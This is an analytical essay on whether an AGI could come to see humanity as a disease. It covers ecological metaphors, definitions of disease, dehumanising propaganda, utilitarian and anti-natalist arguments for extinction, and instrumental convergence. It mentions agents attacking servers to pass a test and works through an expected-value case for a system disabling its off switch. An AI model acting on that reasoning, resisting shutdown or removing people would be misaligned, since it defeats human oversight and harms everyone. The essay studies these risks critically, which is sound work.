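The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and the company's servers held information that might help. Nothing in METR's account suggests that they thought badly of humanity. To regard humanity as a disease, an AGI would need a view about people in general. The best-known claims that humanity is a disease have so far come from people.

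### Where the comparison comes from

In 1955 Alan Gregg, an official of the Rockefeller Foundation, compared the world to a living organism and human population growth to the spread of cancer cells. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *The Rise and Fall of Humanity* quotes him saying "the world has cancer". According to MacDougall's *Humans as Cancer*, Gregg also thought city slums resembled the dead tissue inside tumours, and he hoped the comparison would lead people to restrain themselves.

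The British scientist James Lovelock made it more plausible to think of the Earth as a patient. In the early 1970s he and the biologist Lynn Margulis proposed the Gaia hypothesis, that living things and their surroundings form a single system that keeps the climate and the air suitable for life. Lovelock's *Geophysiology* (1986) suggested a new profession of planetary medicine to look after this system. He came to compare humanity to a disease only gradually. MacDougall quotes him as saying in 1988 that people are "not in any way like a tumor", and in 1991 that they behave in some ways like a pathogen or like tumour cells. Live Science's *Die, Humans! Is Mother Nature Sick of Us?* discusses his 2009 book, in which he called humanity "Earth's infection".

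Warren Hern, a Colorado physician who has studied population growth in the Peruvian Amazon, has taken the comparison furthest. CU Boulder's *Doctor's diagnosis for the Earth* (2022) describes his proposal to rename the species *Homo ecophagus*, the man who devours the ecosystem. Hern's *Is Humanity a Cancer on the Planet?* (2023) lists the features humanity shares with a malignant tumour: rapid uncontrolled growth, invasion and destruction of its surroundings, spread to distant places, and de-differentiation, in which cells lose their specialised form. MacDougall's example of de-differentiation is farmers replacing varied ecosystems with single crops. Hern calls the comparison a hypothesis as well as a metaphor because he thinks evidence could refute it.

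In *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep billions of people in a simulated world. Agent Smith, one of the programs that police it, tells a captured rebel that every other mammal reaches an equilibrium with its surroundings, while humans multiply until they use everything up and then move on. He says only a virus does the same. In Scott Manning's *Smith Interrogates Morpheus Transcript*, the speech ends: "You are a plague, and we are the cure."

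Smith is wrong about mammals. Deer without predators can multiply until they strip their own food supply and starve. He differs from Gregg, Lovelock and Hern mainly in saying "you" where they said "we". They wanted people to behave differently, but nothing Smith's prisoner could do would change his diagnosis.

### What counts as a disease

The philosopher Christopher Boorse defines disease as impaired function. A body part's function is what it typically contributes to survival and reproduction in its species, and the part is diseased if it works well below the usual level for the species, sex and age. Boorse (2024), in *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, defends this definition against Jerome Wakefield, who thinks impaired function is not enough and defines a disorder as a harmful dysfunction. On Wakefield's definition, some mechanism must fail to do what natural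 selection shaped it to do, as when a heart pumps blood badly. The condition must also harm the person by the standards of their culture, as *Is infertility a disease and does it matter?* explains.

The difference matters for conditions that do no harm. Boorse counts a fungal infection of the foot as a disease even in someone who never notices it, whereas Wakefield doesn't count a harmless dysfunction as a disorder. But on both accounts a disease is a disease *of* something. "All diagnoses are of the person," Boorse writes, and he means this to include diseases that never spread beyond the foot. So anyone who calls humanity a disease has to name a patient. (Strictly, a virus isn't a disease but a possible cause of one, and a tumour consists of the patient's own cells. Agent Smith calls people a virus, a disease, a cancer and a plague within three sentences.)

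Humanity is usually called a disease of the Earth, but neither definition applies well to a planet. Boorse compares a part with the same part in other members of the species, but we know of only one planet with life on it, and it does not reproduce. Wakefield requires functions that natural selection produced, and planets have not competed to leave offspring. A planet also has no culture, so somebody else would have to set the standards for what harms it. The legal scholar Christopher Stone, whom MacDougall quotes, objected that the Earth's parts do not depend on one another as closely as an organism's organs do.

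Lovelock used a looser definition of health that can apply to a planet. He wrote that the health of a self-regulating system is its capacity to resist disturbance and to return quickly and smoothly to normal. He illustrated this with Daisyworld, a computer model of a planet where daisies regulate the temperature by reflecting or absorbing sunlight. In one simulation, four disasters each killed 40 per cent of the daisies. The planet recovered each time, but less easily as its sun grew hotter. An AGI could adopt Lovelock's definition, measure the Earth's health and correctly conclude that people were damaging it. Whether it acted on that conclusion would depend on whether it cared about the Earth's health.

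The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health* discusses the view that "disease" is a category like "weed" or "vermin". A botanist can study dandelions without mentioning gardeners, but dandelions are weeds only because gardeners don't want them. The entry also separates two judgements, "it is bad for you to be that way" and "it is bad for us if you are that way", and notes that people sometimes pass off the second as the first. The nineteenth-century American doctor Samuel Cartwright diagnosed "drapetomania", a supposed disease that made people run away, in enslaved people who tried to escape. Running away was bad for slave owners, and Cartwright presented it as something wrong with the enslaved people. Wakefield's definition is supposed to prevent this by requiring that the harm fall on the individual who has the condition, as *Should Behavior Harmful to Others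 Be a Sufficient Criterion of Mental Disorders?* explains.

An AGI could misuse the word "disease" in a similar way, by claiming to protect the Earth while serving something else. In The Matrix, Agent Smith tells his prisoner that the future belongs to the machines just before he calls humanity a disease of the planet.

### The argument in four premises

An AGI could misunderstand medicine completely and still be dangerous, so what matters is the reasoning that would lead it from the comparison to an action. That reasoning needs four premises:

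1. The system values the health of some patient.
2. Humanity harms that patient by existing, and not just through practices that could change.
3. Removing humanity is the best treatment.
4. The system is moved to carry out the treatment whatever it costs people.

To regard humanity as a disease, an AGI would need a patient, meaning something whose health it cared about, and intelligence alone does not provide one. Its designers could give it one, for example by building it to restore damaged ecosystems, or it could acquire one by accident in training. Even a system that cared about life on Earth would have to decide which life to protect. Over two billion years ago, bacteria began to fill the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of what was then alive. The bacteria were like a disease to those organisms, but animals now need the oxygen to breathe. A system that cared about suffering,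 like the one in a scenario by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, would count humans among its patients.

Humans are also part of the biosphere, all life on Earth. Lovelock's 2009 book compares humanity's numbers to polycythaemia, an overpopulation of red blood cells. A person with polycythaemia needs fewer red cells but would die without any.

The premise that humanity does harm just by existing is the one most often rejected by people who compare humanity to a disease. Hern thinks his hypothesis is refutable because "we can decide not to be a cancer". One of his examples is that people can decide to stop making chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that thin the ozone layer (and mostly have). In Resurgence's *I Speak for the Earth*, Lovelock wrote that many human activities do harm only in excess, and named cars, cattle and chainsaws. In *The Earth is about to catch a morbid fever*, he even attributes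 some of the damage to bad luck, because people began polluting when the sun was already too hot for comfort. The same pollution under a cooler sun would presumably have been less dangerous, so the harm can't come from human nature alone.

MacDougall tries to trace the malignancy back one to two million years, to human ancestors who spread out of Africa like cells breaking loose from a tumour. But he also writes that hunter-gatherers kept their numbers to what the land could feed, like normal cells in a healthy body. If they did, humans can live without being a cancer.

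A more defensible version of the premise is that people could change but won't. Hern comes close to saying this when he calls governments "almost completely incapable" of rational choices about growth and destruction. That forecast may be right, but it concerns what people will do without an AGI to help them. An AGI able to remove eight billion people could presumably do a great deal to change how they produce their food and energy.

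This also makes it harder to argue that removal is the best treatment, since a more powerful system would have more alternatives. The strongest argument for removal is that it prevents a relapse, such as people going back to coal after giving it up. A system that cared only about the patient might not accept even a small risk of that. But doctors often leave a disease alone. Boorse writes that "to the pathologist no one is normal", because everybody's body contains some dead or damaged tissue. Prostate cancer often grows too slowly to cause problems. Drastic surgery makes most sense when the patient will otherwise die, and Hern doesn't think the biosphere will. "We can't kill it," he writes, although we could change it so much that we couldn't survive in it.

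A tumour has no interests for a surgeon to consider, but people do, so anyone who moves straight from "humanity is a cancer" to "cut it out" has assumed that people's interests count for nothing. Hern, whose diagnosis is the most severe, wants better access to contraception and abortion. Lovelock's family planted about 20,000 trees, and he said in 2016 that humans should save themselves and not the planet (Johnston, 2016, *Leading environmentalist James Lovelock*). Both men care about people as well as the Earth, but concern for people isn't part of the diagnosis, and a machine might make the diagnosis without it.

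### Three systems with the same facts

Suppose three AGIs have identical knowledge and abilities, but one protects the biosphere, another human health, and the third the output of a factory that depends on human workers and customers. They agree on what each of three policies would do. The numbers below are invented, and 100 is the best possible result.

| Policy | Biosphere | Human health | Factory output |
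|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things as they are | 40 | 70 | 95 |
| Change harmful practices | 85 | 80 | 80 |
| Remove humanity | 95 | 0 | 0 |

The biosphere's protector removes humanity, the protector of human health changes harmful practices, and the factory's protector leaves things as they are. Asked to name a disease, the first might say "humanity", the second "malaria", and the third "rust". As with the planner that controlled a factory and a clinic, the answer depends on the goal, and more intelligence wouldn't change the answer.

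Even when the goal is fixed, the decision depends on the facts. If changing harmful practices would bring the biosphere to 96 rather than 85, its protector would do that and leave people alive. Now suppose the biosphere would reach only 85, but the protector also cares about people, giving human health a weight of $w$ and the biosphere a weight of 1. Removing humanity scores 95, and changing practices scores $85 + 80w$, which is higher whenever $w$ is more than 0.125. The system would therefore spare people if it cared about human health more than an eighth as much as it cared about the biosphere. Other numbers would give another threshold, but some concern for people can be enough to reverse the decision without changing the diagnosis.

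### Hatred, contempt, fear and indifference

Regarding humanity as a disease is different from hating or despising it, the attitudes people often attribute to a dangerous AGI. The three attitudes require different things of the system, and different things would stop it from doing harm.

| Attitude | What the system needs to have | What would stop the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hatred | A wish for people to suffer or die, for its own sake | Losing the wish |
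| Contempt | A ranking that puts people low | Often nothing, since it may do no harm |
| Fear | An expectation that people will harm it or its goals | People losing the power to do so |
| Disgust | An aversion to contact with people | Distance |
| Treating people as an obstacle | A goal that people are blocking | People getting out of the way |
| Indifference | A goal that gives people no weight | Harm costing more than it gains |
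| Regarding humanity as a disease | A patient it values, and a belief that humanity as such harms it | Evidence that the patient can recover with people around |

As the table uses the word, a machine can "fear" people without feeling afraid, if it expects them to switch it off and acts to prevent this. Hatred is harder to reduce to a calculation, because it gives the machine a reason to hurt people who neither threaten it nor are useful to it.

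An AGI that unemotionally regarded humanity as a disease would be treating every person as an obstacle to its goal, the health of some patient. This would be worse for people than most cases of being treated as an obstacle because they couldn't get out of the way, except perhaps by leaving the planet.

Something can be indifferent to people without holding any view about them. Lovelock wrote in 1988 that if the Earth is a vast living organism, it will eventually eliminate any species that damages it, with no more pity than a missile's guidance system has for the target. In his account, the species dies out because the conditions it needs disappear, not because the Earth regards it as a disease, as the wording might suggest.

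Agent Smith shows how easily different attitudes toward humanity can be mixed. After his speech, he tells the prisoner that he can't stand the smell of humans and feels that it has somehow infected him. He wants the codes to the rebels' city because he will be free to leave once the machines have destroyed it. Calling humanity a disease gives him a reason to cure the planet, his disgust gives him a reason to get away from people, and his plan treats the rebels as an obstacle. The machines he works for, which he calls the cure, keep billions of people alive as a crop.

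### Disgust and propaganda

Humans are quick to see one another as a disease partly because real diseases killed so many of their ancestors. Psychologists call the mental mechanisms that help people avoid infection the "behavioural immune system". According to *How does disgust regulate social rejection?*, signs of infection prompt disgust, thoughts about illness and an urge to keep away. Blood, faeces and vomit, which can all spread disease, seem to disgust people everywhere.

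These mechanisms give many false alarms because touching something infected could be fatal, while avoiding something harmless usually does little harm. *An Overprotective Nose?* compares this to a fire alarm that goes off when somebody is cooking. An unfamiliar appearance can be enough to trigger a false alarm, and researchers have linked disgust to prejudice against ethnic and sexual minorities. *Intergroup biologization and outgroup prejudice in the time of COVID‐19* uses the same theory to explain why discrimination against Chinese people increased after the virus spread from Wuhan, with some businesses refusing to let them in.

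Much of this evidence is correlational, and the theory does not make prejudice inevitable. Kusche and Barker (2019), in *Pathogens and Immigrants*, point out that if the trigger is unfamiliarity, education, public policy and rhetoric can still influence how people react. The reaction also extends beyond minorities. The three studies in *Distrust As a Disease Avoidance Strategy* found that people who are more easily disgusted by signs of disease also tend to trust other people less in general. This may be the nearest ordinary human equivalent to disgust at humanity as a whole, and it leads to wariness of strangers.

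Propagandists have deliberately used disgust. Nazi propaganda compared Jews to rats, lice and parasites, and Hutu propaganda before and during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda called Tutsis snakes and cockroaches. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* summarises research on why such language is dangerous. Once people no longer see others as human, they may stop applying moral rules to them. Comparisons to vermin are especially effective because people think of vermin as threatening but unable to think or feel.

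Landry, Orr and Mere (2022), in *Dehumanization and mass violence*, tested part of this account on Nazi propaganda from 1927 to 1945 by analysing the words it used for mental states. In the years before the Holocaust, propagandists increasingly denied that Jews had human mental experiences, which fits the idea that dehumanisation weakens moral concern. After the killing began, however, they credited Jews with more capacity to plan and act. Landry and colleagues suggest that propagandists were now portraying Jews as a cunning enemy. That portrayal is hard to reconcile with the idea of a disease, because people fear and hate an enemy for its intentions and a disease has none. The study covers only what propagandists wrote, not how it affected readers.

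Calling people animals may also cause harm without making them seem less than human. *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* attributes the harm to how socially desirable the targets seem, so an insult like "rat" might work by making people seem bad.

### Whether a machine without human motives could hold the view

Disgust at infection evolved in animals that can catch infections. An AGI without human motives would not have it, and would also lack the loyalty and resentment that propagandists use. The claim that an AGI would be disgusted by humanity therefore conflicts with the claim that it would not share human motives. Each could be true of a different machine, but alien motives are not a reason to expect an AGI to find people repulsive.

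The cold form is still possible, because a system could compare the three policies and choose the one with the highest score for the biosphere without feeling disgust. Calling humanity a disease would add nothing to its reasoning, since a system with no concept of disease would choose the same policy from the same numbers. Even a system with extensive medical knowledge could decide to leave people alone.

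One reply is that a system trained on human writing could learn the emotional form. Its training text would include Agent Smith's speech, Hern's diagnosis and a lot of genocidal propaganda. Somebody might also build an agent to play such a character, and a manifesto against humanity has already appeared on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Sofroniew and colleagues found that human emotion concepts can change what a model does, so learned disgust could affect its actions as well as its words. An agent that consistently played the character and had access to real tools would be dangerous whether or not it felt anything.

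The reply is good, but the danger it describes would come from a machine that had picked up a human motive. A model that learned disgust from human text would also have encountered sympathy there, and many warnings about what happens when people call others vermin. Most people who write about humanity as a cancer are urging readers to stop behaving like one, and most people who write about Nazi propaganda condemn it. That doesn't guarantee safety, because propagandists also grew up among people who valued kindness, and they still made exceptions to it.

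A model would also have to see itself as an outsider. Lovelock and Hern include themselves in the species they diagnose, and a model that imitated them closely would say "we", as Claude did when it wrote about "our ancestors". To say "you are a cancer" instead of "we are a cancer", it would need to play a different character, probably one from science fiction. Any competent language model can write that character's speech on request, so the speech alone is weak evidence of a motive. The evidence would be much stronger if nobody had asked the model to play the part and it gave up something else it wanted in order to harm people.

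## Moral arguments that could turn a well-meaning system against humanity

An AGI might act against people while trying to do the right thing. Philosophers were discussing a version of this problem in the 1950s, without machines in mind. They had noticed that some attractive moral theories seem to imply that anyone with the power to kill everybody ought to use it.

### The ruler with a painless weapon

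The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that utilitarians aim for the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness of the greatest number. Philosophers call the view that only reducing suffering matters negative utilitarianism. R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) argues against it with the example of a ruler who has a weapon that would kill every human being instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive will otherwise suffer at least a little before dying of other causes, and using the weapon would prevent that and all later human suffering. A negative utilitarian would therefore have to say that the ruler has a duty to use it, though nearly everyone else would call doing so wicked.

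The theory can also justify a single murder. Smart points out that a man's future toothaches and illnesses will usually cause him more pain than a quick stab in the back.

Smart uses the story to argue against a moral theory. He is sure that killing everyone would be wicked, so he concludes that a theory requiring it must be wrong. A machine that had the theory as its final goal but lacked Smart's certainty could follow the same steps and conclude that it should use the weapon.

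Smart admits that the story doesn't quite work against Popper, who also wanted people to tolerate the tolerant and to resist tyranny. But he thinks a serious negative utilitarian would override both principles. On that view, tyranny is bad because it leads to misery in the long run, and after the weapon was used there would be no long run. His brother, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, later argued in his own *Negative utilitarianism* that it was uncharitable to read Popper as a negative utilitarian. Popper's other principles matter for anyone designing a machine, because a programmer who copied only the one about suffering would build something like the ruler in the story.

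### Counting happiness as well

Smart's own reply is that the ruler would destroy a great deal of happiness along with the suffering. Knutsson (2019) compares negative utilitarianism with the traditional kind, which counts both. If $p_i$ is the happiness in the life of person $i$ and $n_i$ is the suffering, the two theories give these instructions:

$$\text{negative: minimise } \sum_i n_i \qquad\qquad \text{traditional: maximise } \sum_i (p_i - n_i)$$

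Suppose that people, if left alone, will have 100 units of happiness and 30 of suffering between them. Killing them all would bring both figures to zero. Under negative utilitarianism, which counts only suffering, that outcome is better because suffering falls from 30 to 0. Under traditional utilitarianism, which subtracts suffering from happiness, it is worse because the total falls from 70 to 0.

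But the traditional theory protects people only while nothing else could produce more happiness in their place. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers telling a machine to do whatever is morally right and letting it work out what that is. The designers would give it this goal, so the scenario doesn't depend on intelligence producing moral motivation by itself. Bostrom worries that the right thing might not be good for us. Suppose the machine found that the right act is always the one that leads to the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. It might then convert everything it could reach into "hedonium", material organised to produce pleasant experiences. Running human brains is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so everybody would probably die.

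Bostrom's argument is about what a machine of this design would do if this theory of morality were true, and he does not claim that it is. He suggests a compromise in which the machine sets aside the Milky Way for humans and animals and converts the other hundred billion galaxies. He would prefer that himself, and he thinks someone could choose it and still give morality great weight, since nearly all the possible good would still come about.

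Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, objects that the choice affects only what happens in the Milky Way. The preserve might hold 10<sup>24</sup> thriving beings where there could have been 10<sup>45</sup> even happier ones. Excusing that by pointing to the other galaxies would be like excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. Häggström is right if morality means maximising a total. But he shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, which suggests that neither of them would decide by the total alone.

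Knutsson turns this kind of case into a general argument. Suppose someone could kill the people in the example above and replace them with beings who had 300 units of happiness and 90 of suffering. Under the traditional theory, this would be right, because it would raise net happiness from 70 to 210. Under the negative theory, it would be better to leave people alone, because replacing them would raise suffering from 30 to 90. Knutsson concludes that Smart's story is no reason to drop negative utilitarianism for the traditional kind, since the traditional kind also implies that killing everyone is right in some circumstances. He expects the same result for similar theories, such as those that give extra weight to the worst off.

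He also finds killing for the sake of extra happiness harder to accept than killing to prevent suffering. When people accept killing, it is usually to prevent something worse, as when a police officer shoots somebody who is about to murder others. His more unusual reason is that he doesn't believe positive well-being exists. He says he has mainly felt relief, even at what people would call the peaks of his life. Most people would disagree with him, but the example of replacement doesn't depend on that belief.

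Given Knutsson's comparison, designers are unlikely to solve the problem by adding happiness to a machine's goal. He gives the example of a theory that also values beauty and courage. It could still imply that everybody should be killed if a happier and more beautiful world would replace this one and the killing was consistent with a courageous character. Under all these theories, the machine should get the best result by whatever means. A rule against killing people who want to live limits the means, so it would forbid both the ruler's weapon and the hedonium.

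### Metzinger's benevolent superintelligence

A machine that counts happiness as well as suffering could still turn against humanity. In a footnote, Häggström imagines a traditional utilitarian machine that discovers that every conscious being has more suffering than pleasure in its life. The best achievable total would then be zero, in a world with no conscious beings, so the machine would set about exterminating all conscious life. Häggström reports being mostly happy himself, but he sees no reason why evolution couldn't have deluded people about how happy they are.

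The German philosopher Metzinger (2017) develops the idea much further in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, asking how a machine that sincerely wanted the best for people might come to accept anti-natalism. This is the view that coming into existence is bad, or that people ought not to have children.

In one hypothetical scenario, humans have built a superintelligence that is better than they are at everything, including moral reasoning, and they accept it as an authority on ethics. Nothing went wrong in its training, and it respects their interests and has kept the values they gave it.

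The system then studies conscious creatures and finds that they suffer, and fail to get what they want, far more often than they could ever discover themselves. It also finds that biological creatures almost never reach even a neutral balance over their lives, and that they don't notice because evolution built self-deception into their nervous systems.

The superintelligence next compares suffering with joy. Suffering is more than the opposite of happiness, because it brings an urgent need for change and a sense of losing control. People dimly recognise this when they think it more urgent to help someone in pain than to make a contented person happier. The superintelligence infers that people already value reducing suffering above increasing happiness, though they have never put it that way to themselves.

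The superintelligence in Metzinger's story also knows that nobody can suffer from not existing, so it concludes that non-existence would be best for all future self-conscious beings on Earth. It expects people to disagree and attributes this to "existence bias", Metzinger's term for their evolved drive to go on existing whether or not it is good for them. The story ends with the superintelligence deciding "to act benevolently", but Metzinger does not say what it does.

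Metzinger means the scenario to show that a machine could arrive at anti-natalism for purely ethical reasons, and that one can describe this without contradiction. He says that it isn't a prediction and that he doesn't assign it a probability. The scenario doesn't depend on moral realism, which he rejects. His superintelligence has no access to moral facts and only tries to make people's own values consistent.

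Metzinger accepts that the claim about how much people suffer might be false, or that people could make it false. Meditation, new drugs or changes to the brain might give them lives in which good experiences outweigh suffering, and the superintelligence might help. He calls this Scenario 2. Wild animals would still suffer, and he thinks even a superintelligence might be unable to end that.

Metzinger writes that anti-natalists generally don't want to kill anyone, and near the end of his essay he imagines the machine gently trying to persuade people. But the goal he gives it is to minimise preference frustration that somebody *consciously experiences*. Someone killed instantly and without warning never experiences the frustration of their wish to live, so the death adds nothing to the total the machine is trying to reduce. If that were its only goal, it would have the same reason as Smart's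 ruler to use the painless weapon. The machine also respects people's interests, which might stop it, but Metzinger doesn't say whether that respect or the goal would take priority. He predicts that humans would immediately declare war on it.

### Whether wanting to live is a bias

Existence bias is important to the scenario because the machine can use it to dismiss every objection. Whether someone says that their life is going well or offers an argument, the machine can attribute what they say to the bias.

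Benatar (2015), in *'We Are Creatures That Should Not Exist'*, supports part of this idea by citing psychological research suggesting that most people underestimate how much in their lives is bad. This could be a bias in the ordinary sense of a tendency to get the facts wrong. Wanting to go on living is different because it isn't a belief about how pleasant life is. A mountaineer who knows exactly how cold and frightened she will be on a climb, and still wants to go, hasn't made a factual mistake.

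Gloor makes a related complaint in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*. He has considerable sympathy for the idea of existence bias and for prioritizing suffering, but he thinks Metzinger leaves out people's life goals and whatever gives their lives meaning.

Gloor also doubts that anyone could simply tell a machine to work out ethics, because the designers would first have to decide what they meant by "ethics", and people disagree about that. A machine that learned people's values from their choices would never discover existence bias, because it would treat the choice to go on living as evidence of what people value. A machine could instead try to work out what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent, but there are many ways to make a person's conflicting wishes consistent, and some would preserve the wish to live. So the designers' early decisions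 could determine whether the machine treated that wish as a mistake, and an anti-natalist conclusion might reflect those decisions more than human values.

The obvious precaution is to forbid that conclusion in advance. Gloor sees a drawback in this, because people have had serious moral blind spots before and might have one here. He suggests that people might reasonably accept the machine's view if it could persuade them by argument alone, without tricks. Metzinger's machine would find this test hard to pass, since it expects most people never to agree. If it went ahead after failing to persuade them, it would be overriding their preferences about their own lives, even if it meant well.

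### The harm humans do to others

The anti-natalism in Metzinger's scenario is for the benefit of the people who would otherwise be born. The philosopher David Benatar has another argument, which he calls misanthropic because it rests on what humans do to everybody else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it two premises:

1. People have a presumptive duty not to create new members of a species that does enormous harm and will probably go on doing it.
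2. Humans do enormous harm.

Benatar argues that people have a presumptive duty not to create new members of a species that causes vast suffering and death. Since humans are such a species, he concludes that people have a presumptive duty not to have children. As evidence of the harm humans do, he cites the history of genocide, damage to the environment and the killing of animals. Every year people slaughter more than 63 billion chickens, pigs, cattle and other land animals for food, and kill about 103.6 billion aquatic animals for food and other uses. He defends the duty by asking what people would think of someone who bred a new species of animal as destructive as humans are.

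"Presumptive" means the duty applies unless there is a good enough reason to set it aside. Prospective parents might reply that their child will do more good than harm. Benatar doubts that they could know this, and in *The Misanthropic Argument for Anti-natalism* (2015) he concludes that the duty is very rarely defeated, if ever.

Of these arguments, Benatar's case against having children is the closest to the disease claim, because it treats humanity as a source of harm to others. But he rejects "speciecide", his term for killing off humanity. He argues that people lose something by dying, though they lose nothing by never existing, and that killing violates the rights of anyone who would prefer to live. He thinks people have a moral duty to use contraception, but he doesn't want the law to require it. A machine could accept both of his premises and do nothing worse than advise people against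 having children.

To get from Benatar's premises to removing humanity, the machine would need to believe that it may enforce the duty not to have children on people who reject that duty. It could enforce it without killing anyone by making everybody infertile, and humanity would die out within about a century. That would respect the right to life but not the right to decide whether to have children, which many critics of anti-natalism think outweighs the arguments against having them. The last generation would also struggle, with nobody younger to look after it.

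Here too, people could change their harmful practices instead. Most of the animals Benatar counts die because people eat them, and the first premise applies only to a species that will probably keep doing enormous harm.

It isn't clear that removing people would reduce suffering. Knutsson notes that if humans disappeared, there would be room for more wild animals, many of which seem to have short and painful lives, and nobody left who might one day help them. But the animals on factory farms would disappear too. The machine would need to weigh these effects against each other, and experts disagree widely about how good or bad farm animals' lives are. Knutsson quotes an agricultural economist and an animal welfare expert who each rated the lives of American farm animals from −10 to 10. They gave caged hens −8 and −7, but the economist gave chickens raised for meat 3, while the welfare expert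 gave them −8.

### Musk's warning about extinctionists

In the autumn of 2023, shortly before a summit on AI safety in Britain, Elon Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan that some environmentalists, whom he called "extinctionists", see humanity as a plague on the Earth. If such people programmed an AI, he said, its goal would be human extinction. His example was Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement and thinks the best thing people can do for the planet is to stop having children. Wright's *Elon Musk* (2023), an article in The Independent, reports Musk's remarks.

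Musk warns that this could happen but gives little reason to think that it will. He moves from Knight's belief in voluntary extinction to an AI that would "engineer that outcome" without explaining why the AI would impose extinction on people. The Star's *Elon Musk warns AI could lead to human extinction* (2023) quotes him as saying that anyone who thinks humans are bad will naturally conclude that they should die out. But even someone who concludes that, as Benatar does, need not think that anybody should make it happen.

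Musk described two dangers. The first is that somebody might deliberately give a powerful machine the goal of killing everyone. The danger would then come from that person, and the machine could pursue the goal without any moral argument. Musk worried more that developers might make an AI "accidentally anti-human" by unintentionally passing on their outlook. This is at least possible, since Gloor also thinks the outcome of a machine's moral reasoning depends on its designers' judgements. Musk's evidence, however, was that ChatGPT would write a poem praising Joe Biden but not one praising Donald Trump, which might show political bias but has little to do with extinction. He also said the most likely outcome of AI is a good one. According to The Star, many experts thought such warnings overblown.

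### Doubt about irreversible acts

A machine convinced by one of these moral arguments might still have a reason to wait, because it could be wrong and could not bring people back if it later found a mistake.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a machine is 90 per cent confident that humanity's future would be bad overall, with a value of −100, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it would be good, with a value of 100. On average, letting people live has a value of −80, and removing them has a value of 0. If it had to decide once and for all, the machine would therefore remove them despite its uncertainty.

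Now suppose it could study the question for longer, at a cost of 1 in extra suffering if the pessimistic view is right, and expected to learn the answer. Nine times out of ten it would lose 1 and then remove humanity after all. One time out of ten it would discover its mistake and humanity would have its good future. The average value of waiting is

$$0.9 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times 100 = 9.1,$$

which is better than removing people now. Waiting wins easily because the machine can still remove people later but can't undo having removed them.

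This reply works only on a machine that doubts its own conclusions and expects to learn more. Metzinger describes his superintelligence as the best analytical philosopher that has ever existed, and it might think it had nothing left to learn. Some ways of letting people live could also be hard to reverse. For example, if people settled other planets and took factory farming with them, a machine that changed its mind might no longer be able to stop them.

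Gloor would prefer designers to build in doubt and disagreement from the start. He wants AI to help people understand their values better and then pursue a compromise that comes close to what each of them wants. He thinks this compromise would most probably rule out universal anti-natalism, because so many people would object to it, but still allow Metzinger's Scenario 2.

### What the machine would have to care about

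Every system in this section that acts for moral reasons has a concern that people would recognise. Smart's ruler wants to end suffering, the hedonium machine wants to do right, and Metzinger's superintelligence is compassionate. A machine that only wanted to count grains of sand would have no reason to act on these arguments. So they can't support a fear of alien minds, since only a mind that shares some of our moral concerns could be moved by them.

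In Smart's and Metzinger's stories, the machine treats suffering as the disease and people as the patients. If it killed them, it would do so to spare them further suffering.

Most people who care about suffering also think that others have a right to live and should have a say in what happens to them, and that anyone planning something irreversible might be mistaken. The dangerous machine would care about suffering without holding these other beliefs. A developer could build one by accident, because suffering is easier to measure than consent. If a system were trained only to reduce a measure of human suffering, a world with no people in it would get a perfect score.

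## How a system could remove people without condemning them

A machine with no moral concerns could still have reasons to get rid of people, even if it didn't hate them or think they were doing harm. It would only need to have a goal and recognize that certain things, such as staying switched on, help with almost any goal.

### Why different goals lead to the same steps

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost all advanced AI systems would protect themselves from harm, protect their goals from modification, and try to acquire resources. He expects that even a chess-playing robot, unless its designers take special precautions, would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. He calls these tendencies drives, meaning that a system will behave this way unless somebody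 prevents it, whether or not it feels any urge.

*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) later shortened the argument about the off switch. A robot that wants to play good chess will play none while it is off, so it should try to stay on. Omohundro reports that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble explaining this to friends, while adults at some of his early lectures stood up and screamed. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) makes an equally simple argument about resources, since the robot needs computing power and could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. Copies in distant places would protect it against accidents. Even with copies, it would usually want to preserve itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to its goal than of anyone else's.

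Bostrom generalized this in 2012 into a claim he called instrumental convergence. Some things would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists survival, unchanged goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Even a modest goal might not limit how many resources an agent seeks. A system with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check and recheck that it had made them properly, as long as it gave up nothing to get them and had nothing better to do.

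People are a threat to the system because they can switch it off, retrain it or build a rival to it. They also use land, energy and computer chips that it could use. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow quotes Yudkowsky's summary that "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but you are made of atoms it can use. Such a system would treat people as an obstacle or a supply, without needing an opinion about whether humanity was a disease.

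### A worked example

Suppose a system's goal is to produce as many units of something as possible. It expects to produce 100 units if it keeps running and none if somebody switches it off first, and it estimates a 30 per cent chance of being switched off. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected output is 0.7 × 100 = 70 units. Disabling the switch would take time and effort that reduce its output by 5 units, to 95, so it disables the switch. The calculation is the same whether the units are paperclips, cured patients or games of chess.

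More generally, let $V$ be what the system expects to produce if it keeps running, $p$ the chance that someone switches it off first, and $c$ the cost of preventing this. Leaving the switch alone is worth $(1-p)V$ and disabling it is worth $V - c$, so disabling it is better whenever

$$pV > c.$$

In the example, $pV$ is 30 and $c$ is only 5. But the example leaves a lot out, and ordinary changes to it reverse the answer.

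| Change to the example | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 70 | 95 |
| The task is short, so the chance of a switch-off is only 2 per cent | 98 | 95 |
| The system dislikes resisting people as much as it would dislike losing 30 units | 70 | 65 |
| Disabling the switch works 60 per cent of the time, and people switch the system off if it fails | 70 | 55 |
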